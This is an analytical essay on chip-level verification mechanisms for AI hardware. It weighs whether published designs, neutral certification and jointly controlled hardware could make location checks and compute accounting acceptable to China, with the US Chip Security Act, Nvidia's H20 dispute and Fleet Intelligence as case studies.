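# Can technical transparency make export-control chip mechanisms acceptable to rival states?

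## The dispute over chip controls as verification tools

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in or attached to a computer chip that reports on or limits where or how someone uses the chip. Most interest in these mechanisms concerns artificial intelligence (AI). Companies train and run the most capable AI systems on large numbers of specialised chips, and the United States restricts the sale of the best of these chips to China. American officials want exported chips to provide evidence of their location to make smuggling harder. Some researchers hope that similar mechanisms could one day verify compliance with an agreement between the two countries on how they develop AI.

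Using chip controls as verification tools would require China to accept a technology that Americans first developed to deny it chips. One view is that this is a design problem, and that a rival would have little left to fear if the developers published how the mechanism works and let a neutral body test it. Another view is that the rival distrusts the tool because of who built it, who controls it and what it is for, and that openness changes none of these.

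### Why enforcement moved onto the chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, runs the controls. Companies need a BIS licence to send advanced AI chips to restricted countries. BIS has widened these rules since October 2022. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the aim as limiting Chinese companies' access to the computing power needed for frontier AI, for both military and civilian purposes.

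The restrictions are not a complete ban. In January 2026, BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced that the agency would consider licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case. Chips qualify only below set limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth, which Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) puts at roughly the level of the H200. Since 19 November 2026, the rules have also covered data centres in other countries that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The same rule added licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, because BIS feared that buyers there would pass chips on.

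BIS can decide where chips may be exported but has few ways to find out where they end up. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how the agency tracks goods through a long chain of distributors and resellers with a small budget and outdated technology. Physical inspections can also fail. The paper cites a 2026 indictment in which US prosecutors accuse three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of staging an inspection, using non-working replica servers with labels and serial-number stickers in place of equipment already in China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

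A chip that can identify itself over a network is harder to replace with an empty box. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is an early statement of this idea. It names export-control enforcement as an especially promising near-term use and places international agreements among the later ones. The US government has since taken up export-control enforcement. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the White House's AI Action Plan called for location features "to ensure that the chips are not in countries of concern", and the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require location checks or similar monitoring. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, announced on 30 November 2026 that a newer kind of cloud company must use its tracking software outside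 the United States (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

### Reporting and disabling

Most of these proposals rest on attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its identity or the software it runs. The chip signs a message with a secret key that no other chip has, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. To verify location, a server at a known place sends the chip a signal and measures how long the signed answer takes to arrive. The delay gives a rough upper limit on the chip's distance from the server.

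Metering counts how much computing a chip has done. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call it compute accounting in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. Meters on the chip record clock cycles or another sign of activity, and the chip signs the total so that an outsider could check whether a developer's training run had exceeded an agreed size.

Remote licensing can disable a chip, whereas attestation, location verification and metering only report on it. O'Gara and colleagues describe a version in which the chip works only while it holds a valid licence, a cryptographic key that expires after a set amount of computation. The owner must then obtain a new key from the issuing authority. CNAS proposed a similar "operating license", which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. Because the issuer can disable the chip remotely by withholding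 the next key, the arrangement amounts to a kill switch.

Engineers can easily combine the two kinds of mechanism. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, discusses "region locking", in which a chip shuts down or loses some capability if nobody can verify its location. *5G CATS* (2026) pairs a location check over mobile networks with an interlock that erases the chip's key. In its simulations, an interlock that acted on a single failed check disabled compliant chips, so the design waits for a pattern of failures. With an interlock, a measurement error that would prompt a follow-up call in a reporting-only system can leave the owner unable to use the chip.

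### What a delay can prove

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a signal takes T milliseconds to travel one way, the chip can be at most D = 200 × T kilometres from the server. The server normally measures the round trip and halves that time to get T.

Suppose a server in Singapore receives a chip's answer after 10 milliseconds. The signal had at most 5 milliseconds for each direction, so at fibre speed the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, some 300 kilometres away, but not on the Chinese mainland, which is well over 1,500 kilometres away. This holds even if the owner has found a faster route than fibre, because light in a vacuum covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, which would raise the limit to only 1,500 kilometres. For a server in Seoul, a 10-millisecond answer would not rule out the mainland, because the Chinese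 city of Qingdao is about 600 kilometres away. To exclude Qingdao at fibre speed, the answer would have to arrive in under 6 milliseconds.

The calculation gives a maximum distance but no direction. A long delay does not necessarily mean a long distance, because internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues. IAPS traced a packet from Moscow to New York along a route of 11,050 kilometres, although the cities are about 7,500 kilometres apart. It also gives an average round trip of 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is nine times as far. A round trip of 356 milliseconds gives a maximum distance of 35,600 kilometres. No two places on Earth are that far apart, so the measurement does not rule out any location.

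Several servers together can narrow down a chip's location. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test in which 169 measuring points placed a server within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and rejected all 11 decoy sites. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimated accuracy of about 20 miles at best. This is enough to tell most countries apart, but a slow response may come from either a smuggled chip or a bad connection.

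Even a fast answer is evidence of a chip's location only if that chip sent it and the server reported the timing accurately. Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might extract the chip's key, and another machine near the server could then answer in its place. Whoever controls a server can also falsify its timings. IAPS notes that servers inside China would locate chips more precisely but would be within reach of the Chinese military. That is a security problem for an American enforcement system. An agreement between the two states would have to settle who may run the servers, since China would have the same worry about American ones.

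### From denial to mutual verification

In a system of denial, one state checks another's chips, while in mutual verification both states check each other under rules they have both accepted. The measurement can be identical, and the proposals already share most of their tools. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, four include on-chip verification, four include kill switches, and three even keep export controls on AI chips. The paper examines only technical feasibility and expressly sets aside frictions over sovereignty, but most of the differences between denial and mutual verification concern sovereignty.

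| | Denial | Mutual verification |
|---|---|---|
| Chips under check | Exports that might reach the rival | Declared chips in both states |
| Rules | One state writes and changes them | Both states must consent to a change |
| Keys and updates | The manufacturer or its government holds them | Neither state can use them alone |
| Timing servers | The manufacturer or its government runs them | Both states can inspect them |
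| Results | One state receives them | Both states receive the same agreed facts |
| After a failed check | Investigation, penalties or a disabled chip | A procedure that both states have agreed |

Some of these changes are technical. For example, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for openly designed verification hardware, includes an option in which a chip could measure its distance from a server and disclose only that it is in a permitted area. Other changes need a treaty, because no chip design can oblige the United States to put its own data centres under the same check.

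Supporters of reuse have a good argument about timing. An agreement might become urgent quickly, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that mechanisms that require new chips would take more than a year to reach a large share of the world's stock. Export controls give governments and companies a reason to pay for the work now. Avellar and Grunewald see them as a chance to test methods that a later agreement could use. The cost is modest, at under $1 million to develop the firmware for delay checks and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the servers. Supporters can also argue that the rival might gain, because Washington would have less reason to forbid the sale of a chip if it could trust reports about how the chip is used. O'Gara and colleagues concede, however, that the necessary confidence might be extremely high. CNAS holds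 that the mechanisms need neither secret monitoring nor back doors, since the user of a chip would make claims that others can check. A state that refuses such checks may instead face foreign inspectors in its data centres, which would be about as intrusive.

Sceptics can answer this from the supporters' own documents, without alleging anything secret. CNAS imagined officials changing export rules through a software update, on chips whose users would have "no choice but to update" when someone found a flaw. It also suggested that the features, once mandatory, could stay unused until they were needed. For Beijing, an accurate account of what such a chip does today is a poor guide to what it will do after the next update. O'Gara and colleagues want access to large-scale computing to depend on rules "agreed by democratic nations", which would require China to follow rules it had no part in writing.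 Location data that China supplied under an AI agreement might also help the United States enforce its export controls, unless the agreement ended those controls or kept the data from being used to enforce them.

The supporters are right that a delay measurement works the same way whichever country uses it. But the sceptic objects to the system around the measurement, where export enforcement and verification between rivals call for different designs. An enforcement agency wants updates that the owner cannot refuse, partly for the good reason that an unpatched chip is easier to cheat with, while a rival state wants the power to refuse them. A chip that only reports, and that its owner's government can freeze and examine, would meet much of the sceptic's objection, but it would be less effective at denying rivals the use of advanced chips, so the United States has less reason to build it.

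### Four objections

Transparency measures meant to make such a mechanism acceptable take three main forms. An open specification is a published design that anyone, including a rival state, can examine. Build matching means showing that the delivered chip or program matches the inspected design or source code. Neutral certification is testing and approval by a body that neither rival controls, which requires more than independence from the seller. The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips, for example, requires independent third-party testing, but BIS specifies that the testing must take place in the United States.

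How much these can achieve depends on what the other state objects to.

**The hidden-function objection** is the fear that the device does something its maker has not disclosed. The usual example is a backdoor, a hidden way to access a device or defeat its security. Publishing the design can in principle answer this objection, but only if buyers can also confirm that the factory built the chip to that design. This is harder to confirm for chips than for software, because a buyer cannot rebuild a chip from its design files as easily as a program from its source code.

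**The control objection** is the fear that another state can change or direct the device through keys, updates, suppliers or laws. Disclosure helps only if the facts are reassuring. An open specification can show that the owner may refuse an update or that two parties must sign it. If it shows that one American company holds the signing key and must obey American law, it confirms China's fear, and the remedy is to change who holds the key. Certification has a similar limit, because the key holder can issue a different version of the software after a laboratory has approved one.

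**The use objection** is that the device, working exactly as described, gathers information or enforces rules that harm the state accepting it. More transparency can strengthen this objection by showing the state precisely how it is harmed. Changing the data the device collects or the rules it enforces could answer the objection.

A state raises the **standing objection** when it refuses a tool because accepting it would concede that the state that built the tool has a right to deny technology. Since the objection is about that right rather than how the device works, no inspection can refute it. It might soften if the checks were reciprocal, the denial ended, or both states built the mechanism together.

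A government can hold several of these objections at once, and the one it states publicly may not be the decisive one. Suspicion of a backdoor is easy to state in public and easy to maintain. The government's response to disclosure is better evidence of its reasons. If it still refuses when inspectors have the full design and can match it to the delivered product, fear of a hidden function was probably not its main reason.

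## China's inquiry into Nvidia's H20 chip and the Chip Security Act

China objected publicly to American chip tracking before any law required it. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over its H20 chip, partly citing American proposals for location checks. The regulator complained of backdoors, a hidden-function objection. Chinese authorities' later actions on purchases suggest that they had other concerns too, and Nvidia did little to address those when it later opened some of its software to inspection.

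### From the bill to the summons

Nvidia developed the H20 for the Chinese market and reduced its performance to comply with US export restrictions. The Trump administration still blocked its sale in April 2025, then lifted the block in mid-July. Members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act in May. Its House sponsors included Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a July revision with marked changes, shows that the original bill gave the Department of Commerce 180 days from enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before export.

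On 21 July the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, warned on its WeChat account that foreign manufacturers might build backdoors into chips and devices and control them remotely. *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), from the Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, also quotes the ministry's suggestion that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips and operating systems. Two days after the warning, the White House published the AI Action Plan, which called for location verification.

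The CAC summoned Nvidia on 31 July because, it said, American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for locating chips and shutting them down remotely were already mature. It told the company to explain the "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and submit supporting materials. Nvidia denied the charge the same day. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that Nvidia's chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them".

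Under Chinese law a summons is not normally a penalty, and the fines that might follow were trivial for Nvidia, with a maximum of 500,000 yuan for the company. A formal cybersecurity review was the larger threat. The CAC opened one into Micron, an American memory-chip maker, on 31 March 2023, and ruled on 21 May that it had failed. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to cut ties with Micron, and private companies became wary of it too. According to Geopolitechs, Nvidia still had a decent chance of convincing the regulator, but the risk of a formal review would probably stay high if Washington kept pushing location checks.

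### What Congress had proposed and what the H20 contained

None of this established that the H20 contained a tracking function or a kill switch. The CAC named no component, test or specific vulnerability in its statement. The Chip Security Act is evidence of what some legislators want in future chips. It had not advanced since its introduction, and even if it had passed immediately, Commerce would have had months to write the rules, so the bill cannot show what was inside chips already on sale.

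The claim that the technology was mature had more support, at least for tracking. Transformer reports a successful demonstration of delay-based location checks on Nvidia's H100, which is from the same Hopper generation as the H20. It also cites James Petrie, a computer security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, who points out that, according to Nvidia's documentation, the processors already contain the necessary cryptographic key. Nvidia privately told Foster that tracking was technically feasible, according to an MIT Technology Review story that Newsroom America summarised in November 2026. But someone would still have to install software that uses the key and set up the timing servers.

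The regulator had less evidence to support its concern about remote shutdown. American researchers had proposed licensing schemes that could disable a chip, but proposals in think-tank reports do not show that the H20 has such a function.

Nvidia's denial may well have been true, but a Chinese buyer could not confirm it, because Nvidia publishes neither the chip's design nor its firmware (the low-level software that runs on the chip itself). The denial also covered only the chip as sold, so a regulator could believe all of it and still raise the control objection, since Nvidia signs the firmware. The CAC would have found better support for that objection in American documents, such as CNAS's proposal for software updates, than it found for a backdoor.

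### Security complaint or industrial policy

Chinese state media backed the regulator. On 1 August People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, published a commentary demanding "convincing security proofs" from Nvidia. Ten days after the summons, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, argued that the H20 was unsafe. It also made two complaints unrelated to security, that the chip was neither advanced nor environmentally friendly, and said consumers could choose not to buy it.

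The authorities then tried to limit purchases of foreign chips. Bloomberg reported in August that they had sent notices to Chinese companies discouraging use of the H20, particularly for government work. In September, the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told the country's largest technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia made for China. By November, according to Reuters, government guidance required new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips.

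These measures support a rival explanation, that Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips and found a security complaint useful. The Ministry of State Security had recommended domestic chips before the summons, and the restrictions soon reached products that were not involved in it. The Financial Times also reported that regulators had first asked Chinese chipmakers how their products compared with Nvidia's, and had concluded that the Chinese chips now matched those Washington allowed Nvidia to sell. Transformer describes efforts to triple China's output of AI chips within a year.

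American officials had also given Beijing a reason to refuse the H20. According to Geopolitechs, scepticism about the chip rose sharply in China after the US Treasury and Commerce secretaries described it as outdated and said its sale could help curb the growth of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. China's Ministry of Commerce flatly denied having asked for the H20's return. A government has grounds to refuse a chip, whatever it contains, if the seller's government presents it as a way to hold back local industry.

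Still, the security complaint was not necessarily a pretext. The CAC summoned Nvidia eight days after the AI Action Plan was released, and it was responding to real American proposals. Washington had also just shown that it could cut off the supply at will, by stopping H20 sales in April and restoring them in July. Reducing China's dependence on American chips is therefore as much a security policy as an industrial one.

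Beijing's response to full disclosure would have helped to separate the two explanations, but Nvidia publicly offered only a denial and no access to the design. The rule on state-funded data centres is more revealing. It excludes all foreign chips, so greater transparency could not have made the H20 eligible for those data centres.

### What the latest bill would require

The newest published wording of the Chip Security Act is in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which Huizenga (2026) offered in late June for inclusion in the House's annual defence bill. It is looser than the original wording, which as late as August 2025 still required a mechanism "that permits location verification" (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). The June 2026 text requires one that can reliably verify whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", which covers every country under a US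 arms embargo, including China. Commerce would have a year to issue the final rule, and could set different requirements for different regions and companies.

Checking a chip's location by signal is now one of several options in the bill. Another is periodic audits or inventories at the site where the chip is supposed to be. A company could also periodically confirm that no chips are missing. The bill calls this an attestation, but it is a statement by the company and involves no signature from the chip. An American company that uses this option must show that it or its subsidiaries keep continuous control over the chips, from operation and repair to disposal. Commerce could also accept any other method it considers convincing.

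Each method raises a different problem for a state with China's worries. An audit adds no code to the chip, so it creates no opportunity to add a hidden function, but it brings inspectors into the data centre. A signal check needs no inspectors, but it requires software that responds to a server someone else trusts. The American company's confirmation avoids both problems by keeping the chips under American control, which is what the control objection most directly opposes.

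*Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared such methods from the enforcer's side. Tavenner (2026) interviews one of its authors, Jacob Feldgoise, in *Should We Track AI Chips?* The study covered five categories: in-person inspections, mail inspections, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes satellite positioning, network mapping and signal timing. To count as effective, a method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal timing met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

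CSET then compared the costs of those two in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing. Feldgoise still calls the limitations of signal timing serious and recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious cases. One of those limitations, according to Voltgrid News, is that the method cannot show who is using a chip, so it would miss a Chinese company that rents computing power from a data centre in Malaysia. None of CSET's four criteria concerns whether the country where the chip sits would accept the check. That is reasonable for a study of export enforcement, but a method can score well on those criteria and still fail as a tool for mutual verification.

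Other provisions bear on China's objections. Commerce may keep a record of the location and current end user of every chip the law covers, and may require companies to supply this information. Within two years it must study improvements to the mechanisms, including ways to prevent "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of the chips, and it may later require those improvements. A Chinese engineer who inspected the first version of a mechanism would therefore learn little about what Commerce might require several years later.

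The bill offers less protection against kill switches than its supporters suggest. It includes a rule of construction, a clause that limits how courts and officials may interpret a law. They may not read the section as directing Commerce to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or that would meaningfully undermine its cybersecurity. This does not forbid Commerce from requiring a kill switch, because a department can sometimes do under one law what another does not direct it to do. The same list of rules leaves Commerce's other export enforcement powers intact.

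### Progress through Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the bill in March 2026, and the bill-tracking page *HR-3447-119* records a vote of 42 to 0. In July, news broke that the Senate planned to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. The AI Overwatch Act would bar for at least 18 months sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines.

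The Chinese embassy in Washington responded within days. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, quotes its spokesperson, Liu Chang, who urged the United States to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology and to stop "blocking and hobbling Chinese companies". Liu mentioned neither backdoors nor tracking in the remarks Chow quotes. His argument is close to the standing objection, since he was disputing America's right to restrict the trade at all. But he was answering three bills at once, and only one concerned location checks, so his silence on backdoors does not mean Beijing had dropped that complaint.

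Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a Politico report that on 3 December 2026 Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures for the first time. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills. At a hearing the same day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of diversion.

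As of 4 December the measures were not yet law and Congress was still preparing to release the final text, which may differ from Huizenga's June wording. The defence bill is likely to pass, since Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century.

### Nvidia's open-source agent

Nvidia followed its denial with a longer public statement against kill switches and backdoors. In December 2025, it announced an optional service for monitoring chips in data centres. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, which sends readings such as temperature, power use and errors to a dashboard on Nvidia's servers. Nvidia promised to publish the agent's source code for "transparency and auditability", so that customers could inspect that part of the service. It also repeated that its chips had no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU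 Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported that Nvidia released the service as Fleet Intelligence in May 2026.

Nvidia suggests that customers read the agent's published source code or write sample output to their own machines to see what it collects. They can also use the code to check the company's assurance that the agent only reads data and never changes the machine's settings. If they compile the agent themselves, they don't need to verify that a prebuilt copy matches the published source, though this applies only to this one piece of software.

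But the agent is the outermost layer of the system, and it passes on reports from firmware that Nvidia keeps closed. It sends the data to servers that Nvidia runs, and customers cannot see how Nvidia analyses it or who else receives it. The keys used to check a chip's integrity matter most. The chip measures its own software and signs the measurements with a key whose certificate traces back to Nvidia. The agent sends these to an Nvidia server, which compares them with reference values that Nvidia produced when it built the firmware and returns a pass or a fail.

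| Part of the system | What a customer can check | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent on the customer's machine | Source code and outgoing data | The customer installs it; Nvidia maintains it |
| Chip firmware | Whether it matches Nvidia's reference values | Nvidia |
| Attestation and dashboard servers | Only the results they return | Nvidia |
| Signing keys and reference values | That a signature traces back to Nvidia | Nvidia |

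A pass proves only that the chip is running the firmware Nvidia intended. That is useful to a cloud company that fears hackers have altered its chips, but much less useful to a buyer who distrusts Nvidia. The service also offers no attestation for Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H20 that China complained about.

Nvidia also changed the purpose of Fleet Intelligence within a year. This is the tracking software that it decided in November 2026 to make compulsory for some foreign cloud companies. Nvidia had introduced it as a voluntary aid to keeping data centres running well, but Martin reports that the company now describes it as a tool for verifying the identity and location of products for export compliance. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the system judges whether chips are at authorised sites partly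 from communication delays. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia did not say when the requirement starts, which chips it covers, what happens to companies that refuse, or whether US officials will receive the data outside audits.

Reading all of the agent's code in May would not have warned a customer of this, because the decisive change was in Nvidia's terms of business. Open code lets customers check what data a program sends, but it doesn't control how the company receiving the data uses it or guarantee that an optional program stays optional.

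Not all Chinese coverage of the requirement was hostile. *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), a technology news item carried by the large Chinese portal 凤凰网, tells readers not to mistake Fleet Intelligence for a GPS locator inside the chip or a remote shutdown system. The item comes from a trade publication, so it is weak evidence of the government's view, but it shows that a Chinese technology writer could describe the tool accurately from public information. Nvidia's disclosures were enough for that writer to distinguish location checks from the more alarming functions that the CAC had alleged.

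### The supporters' reply

Supporters of the Chip Security Act make the same distinction. *The Chip Security Act*, from CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, argues that a location check is not a backdoor, because the chip's owner would know about the software and control it. The group says the check is not a kill switch either, because a chip that failed it would keep working, and that it is not spyware, because it would reveal the chip's position to within about 50 miles but nothing about the models or data on it. The group also rejects comparisons with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in US government access to private messages, because a location check cannot read what a chip is working on.

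This description of the technique is correct, and it answers much of the objection about hidden functions. A signal check needs no secret access, and engineers could publish its code, but the bill does not require them to. Commerce must consult the public, but it may put parts of its reports to Congress in a classified annex. The June text also does not require manufacturers to open their firmware or let foreign laboratories examine it. Nvidia or Commerce could still choose the "transparent" software that CAIS Action Fund describes.

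The reply is weaker on the control objection. CAIS Action Fund claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware, but the clause it quotes is the rule of construction, which only prevents the bill from being read as requiring them. The group also says that location data would stay with companies unless they found evidence of diversion or tampering, but under Huizenga's text Commerce could keep its own record of where each chip is and who uses it. Banning kill switches outright and limiting that record would bring the bill closer to its supporters' description. If they mean what they say, they would give up little by accepting both changes.

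The use objection remains, because supporters of location checks advertise the effect that China would object to. CAIS Action Fund lists "China loses its smuggling pipeline" among the benefits. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The better the checks work, the more computing power China loses. Beijing can hardly defend smuggling in public, which may be one reason it complained about backdoors instead.

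Rehman (2026), a campaigner who supports the system but disclaims any legal expertise, argues in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that Commerce's record of chips should be compulsory, partly because it could help verify a future treaty on AI. The record would give treaty negotiators a partial count of the world's advanced chips. But China would have to rely on a list held only by the US government, and that list would leave out chips inside the United States, which the bill exempts.

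## Openly designed verification hardware for AI chips

The Chip Security Act would leave the firmware, the keys and the record of exported chips under American control. The most complete proposal for a different arrangement is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which is security hardware fitted around an AI chip. Any state could examine its design, and several states could jointly control its rules. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned three reports on FlexHEG, all dated April 2025. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* gives an overview, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers the engineering, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) covers its use between states.

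The United States and China would struggle to agree on a third party to inspect everything in their data centres, even if it reported only whether each had kept its promises. FlexHEG would therefore have a device do the inspecting. Both states would have to trust the device, so the overview requires a fully open design that can also withstand tampering by a state.

### How the hardware would work

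FlexHEG adds a guarantee processor to an AI chip and surrounds both with a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor is a small general-purpose computer that sits between the chip and the rest of the data centre. It can read the data and instructions that pass in either direction, encrypt what leaves, and sign statements about what the chip has done. Petrie and Aarne think the most promising place for the processor is the network interface controller, the component through which a chip exchanges data with the rest of a cluster, because a company other than the chip's designer might be able to modify the controller.

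Suppose two states have agreed to limit the computation used to train any one model. No single chip can measure a whole training run, so the chips have to keep a shared count. Each chip logs the operations of every chip whose work could have influenced its data, and sends the log along with any data it passes on. If chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back, the correct total is 3,000. With only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. Separate entries for A and B prevent this double counting. Even for a million chips, the log would take up only about 30 megabytes. A chip could then sign a statement that the run stayed below the limit, without revealing the exact total or anything about the model.

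A developer could try to cheat by exporting a half-trained model and bringing it back as fresh data with a count of zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor vouch for outside data, or that the device delay it long enough to make the trick impractical. For consecutive training runs, the delay might have to last months.

The enclosure could contain a mesh of fine conductors whose electrical properties change when someone cuts or drills through it. If the device detected such a change, it would erase its secret keys and could no longer sign statements. If the device only reports on past use, inspectors only need to be able to see afterwards that someone has tampered with it. A device that also enforces rules must disable the chip before an intruder can remove the restrictions, for example by discharging capacitors into it. In the overview's design, this self-destruct mechanism is separate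 from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. A Chinese buyer would want proof of that separation more than proof of almost anything else in the design.

The open design covers the guarantee processor and the enclosure, but Nvidia could keep the design of the AI chip inside secret. Openness would therefore address only part of the Chinese regulator's complaint about the H20. A hidden function that needed an outside signal would have to receive it through a processor that China had examined. But a hidden timer could make the chip fail on a set date without any signal, and the processor could not prevent that.

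### Who could change the rules

An ordinary device accepts an update if the manufacturer has signed it. A FlexHEG device could instead require signatures from at least k of n parties, whose public keys the factory would install during assembly. With five parties and a threshold of four, no party could impose an update alone, and any two together could block it. The parties could range from the chip's owner to a group of states, and major changes could need more signatures than minor ones.

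To be sure of a veto, a state needs more than n − k of the votes. Aarne and Petrie warn that if a state has no veto, the others could adopt a rule that slows down a type of chip used mainly by that state. They expect major powers to insist on vetoes, so in their basic scheme a small group of states or blocs must all sign every change. This answers the control objection much better than the American-controlled updates CNAS proposed, because China could refuse any new rule.

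Vetoes create a problem with security patches, however. To make sure that everyone installs them, each version of the software would expire, perhaps after three months, and a device without a newer version would lock. One state could then shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign the next version. Aarne and Petrie would let fewer signatures extend the old version. But if one signature is enough, a state could agree to stricter rules in public while secretly extending the old ones for some of its own data centres. If two of three states must sign, any two could threaten to withhold an extension until the third gave in. A signing device that could not approve conflicting versions might help, though Aarne and Petrie leave its design to future research.

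A device that only reports avoids most of these difficulties. Its owner can decide whether to install an update, because every signed statement shows which version the device is running. The owner can also stop reporting, but this would make the other side suspicious.

Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on reporting would probably also be more stable than one based on enforcement. In their model, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, winning an AI race is worth W, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. The chance that the race ends in catastrophe is c, and the chance that the first side to break the agreement goes on to win is q. Breaking the agreement is better than keeping it only if W × (1 − c) × q is greater than 1. With W = 1.5 and c = 0.1, q would have to exceed about 74%. If the devices only report, the other side can respond as soon as it detects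 a violation, which keeps q closer to 50%. If they enforce rules, a state that has secretly defeated its own devices would be racing against a rival whose chips are still restricted, so q is higher.

These values are assumptions, and the result is sensitive to them. If winning is worth twice as much as a kept agreement, the threshold for q falls to about 56%. But whatever the exact numbers, the comparison between the two kinds of device favours the one that would also worry China less.

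### Three routes to a trusted design

The quickest route is an international review of an existing design. The designers would share their documents and source code, and experts from the other side would ask them to justify each choice. Aarne and Petrie have doubts about commercial security hardware, because companies design it to resist weaker attackers, finish it in a hurry and often build it into proprietary products. They prefer open-source designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. Both provide a root of trust, the part of a computer that checks its software at start-up and protects its cryptographic keys. Google helped found both projects, but anyone can inspect the designs.

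A finished design does not always show why its designers made a particular choice. Aarne and Petrie mention Dual_EC_DRBG, a US standard for generating random numbers that the National Security Agency is suspected of deliberately weakening. They think a detailed review could probably deal with such suspicions, but concede that sufficiently suspicious states may accept only a new design in the long term.

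This concession is a problem for the overview's own plan, which depends on reviewing an existing design. The overview expects US export controls and commercial demand for security to pay for the first versions, and it recommends adding hardware security requirements to export controls to create demand. Washington might then require the hardware in certain foreign data centres, and governments would turn to it for international agreements later, perhaps after a serious AI incident. The overview acknowledges that the early system would not be entirely trustworthy, because no international body would have monitored the factories. By the time governments sought such agreements, China would also have known the hardware for years as part of the system that denied it chips, so even a review that found no problems could leave the standing objection in place.

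The second route is to design the hardware jointly from scratch. Engineers from both sides would have to justify each choice as they made it, so it would be harder to hide a weakness. Joint design could also soften China's objection to accepting an American tool. But it would take longer, and each government might have to reveal some of what it knows about defeating secure hardware. Petrie and Aarne note that people with access to classified information may be better placed to judge which enclosures would withstand an attack by a state.

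Rival blocs that cannot work together that closely could each make their own guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs did not match. A hidden function in one processor could not produce a false report unless the other had the same flaw. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device too, as long as they did not expect the blocs to collude. The duplication might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10%, which Aarne and Petrie consider bearable.

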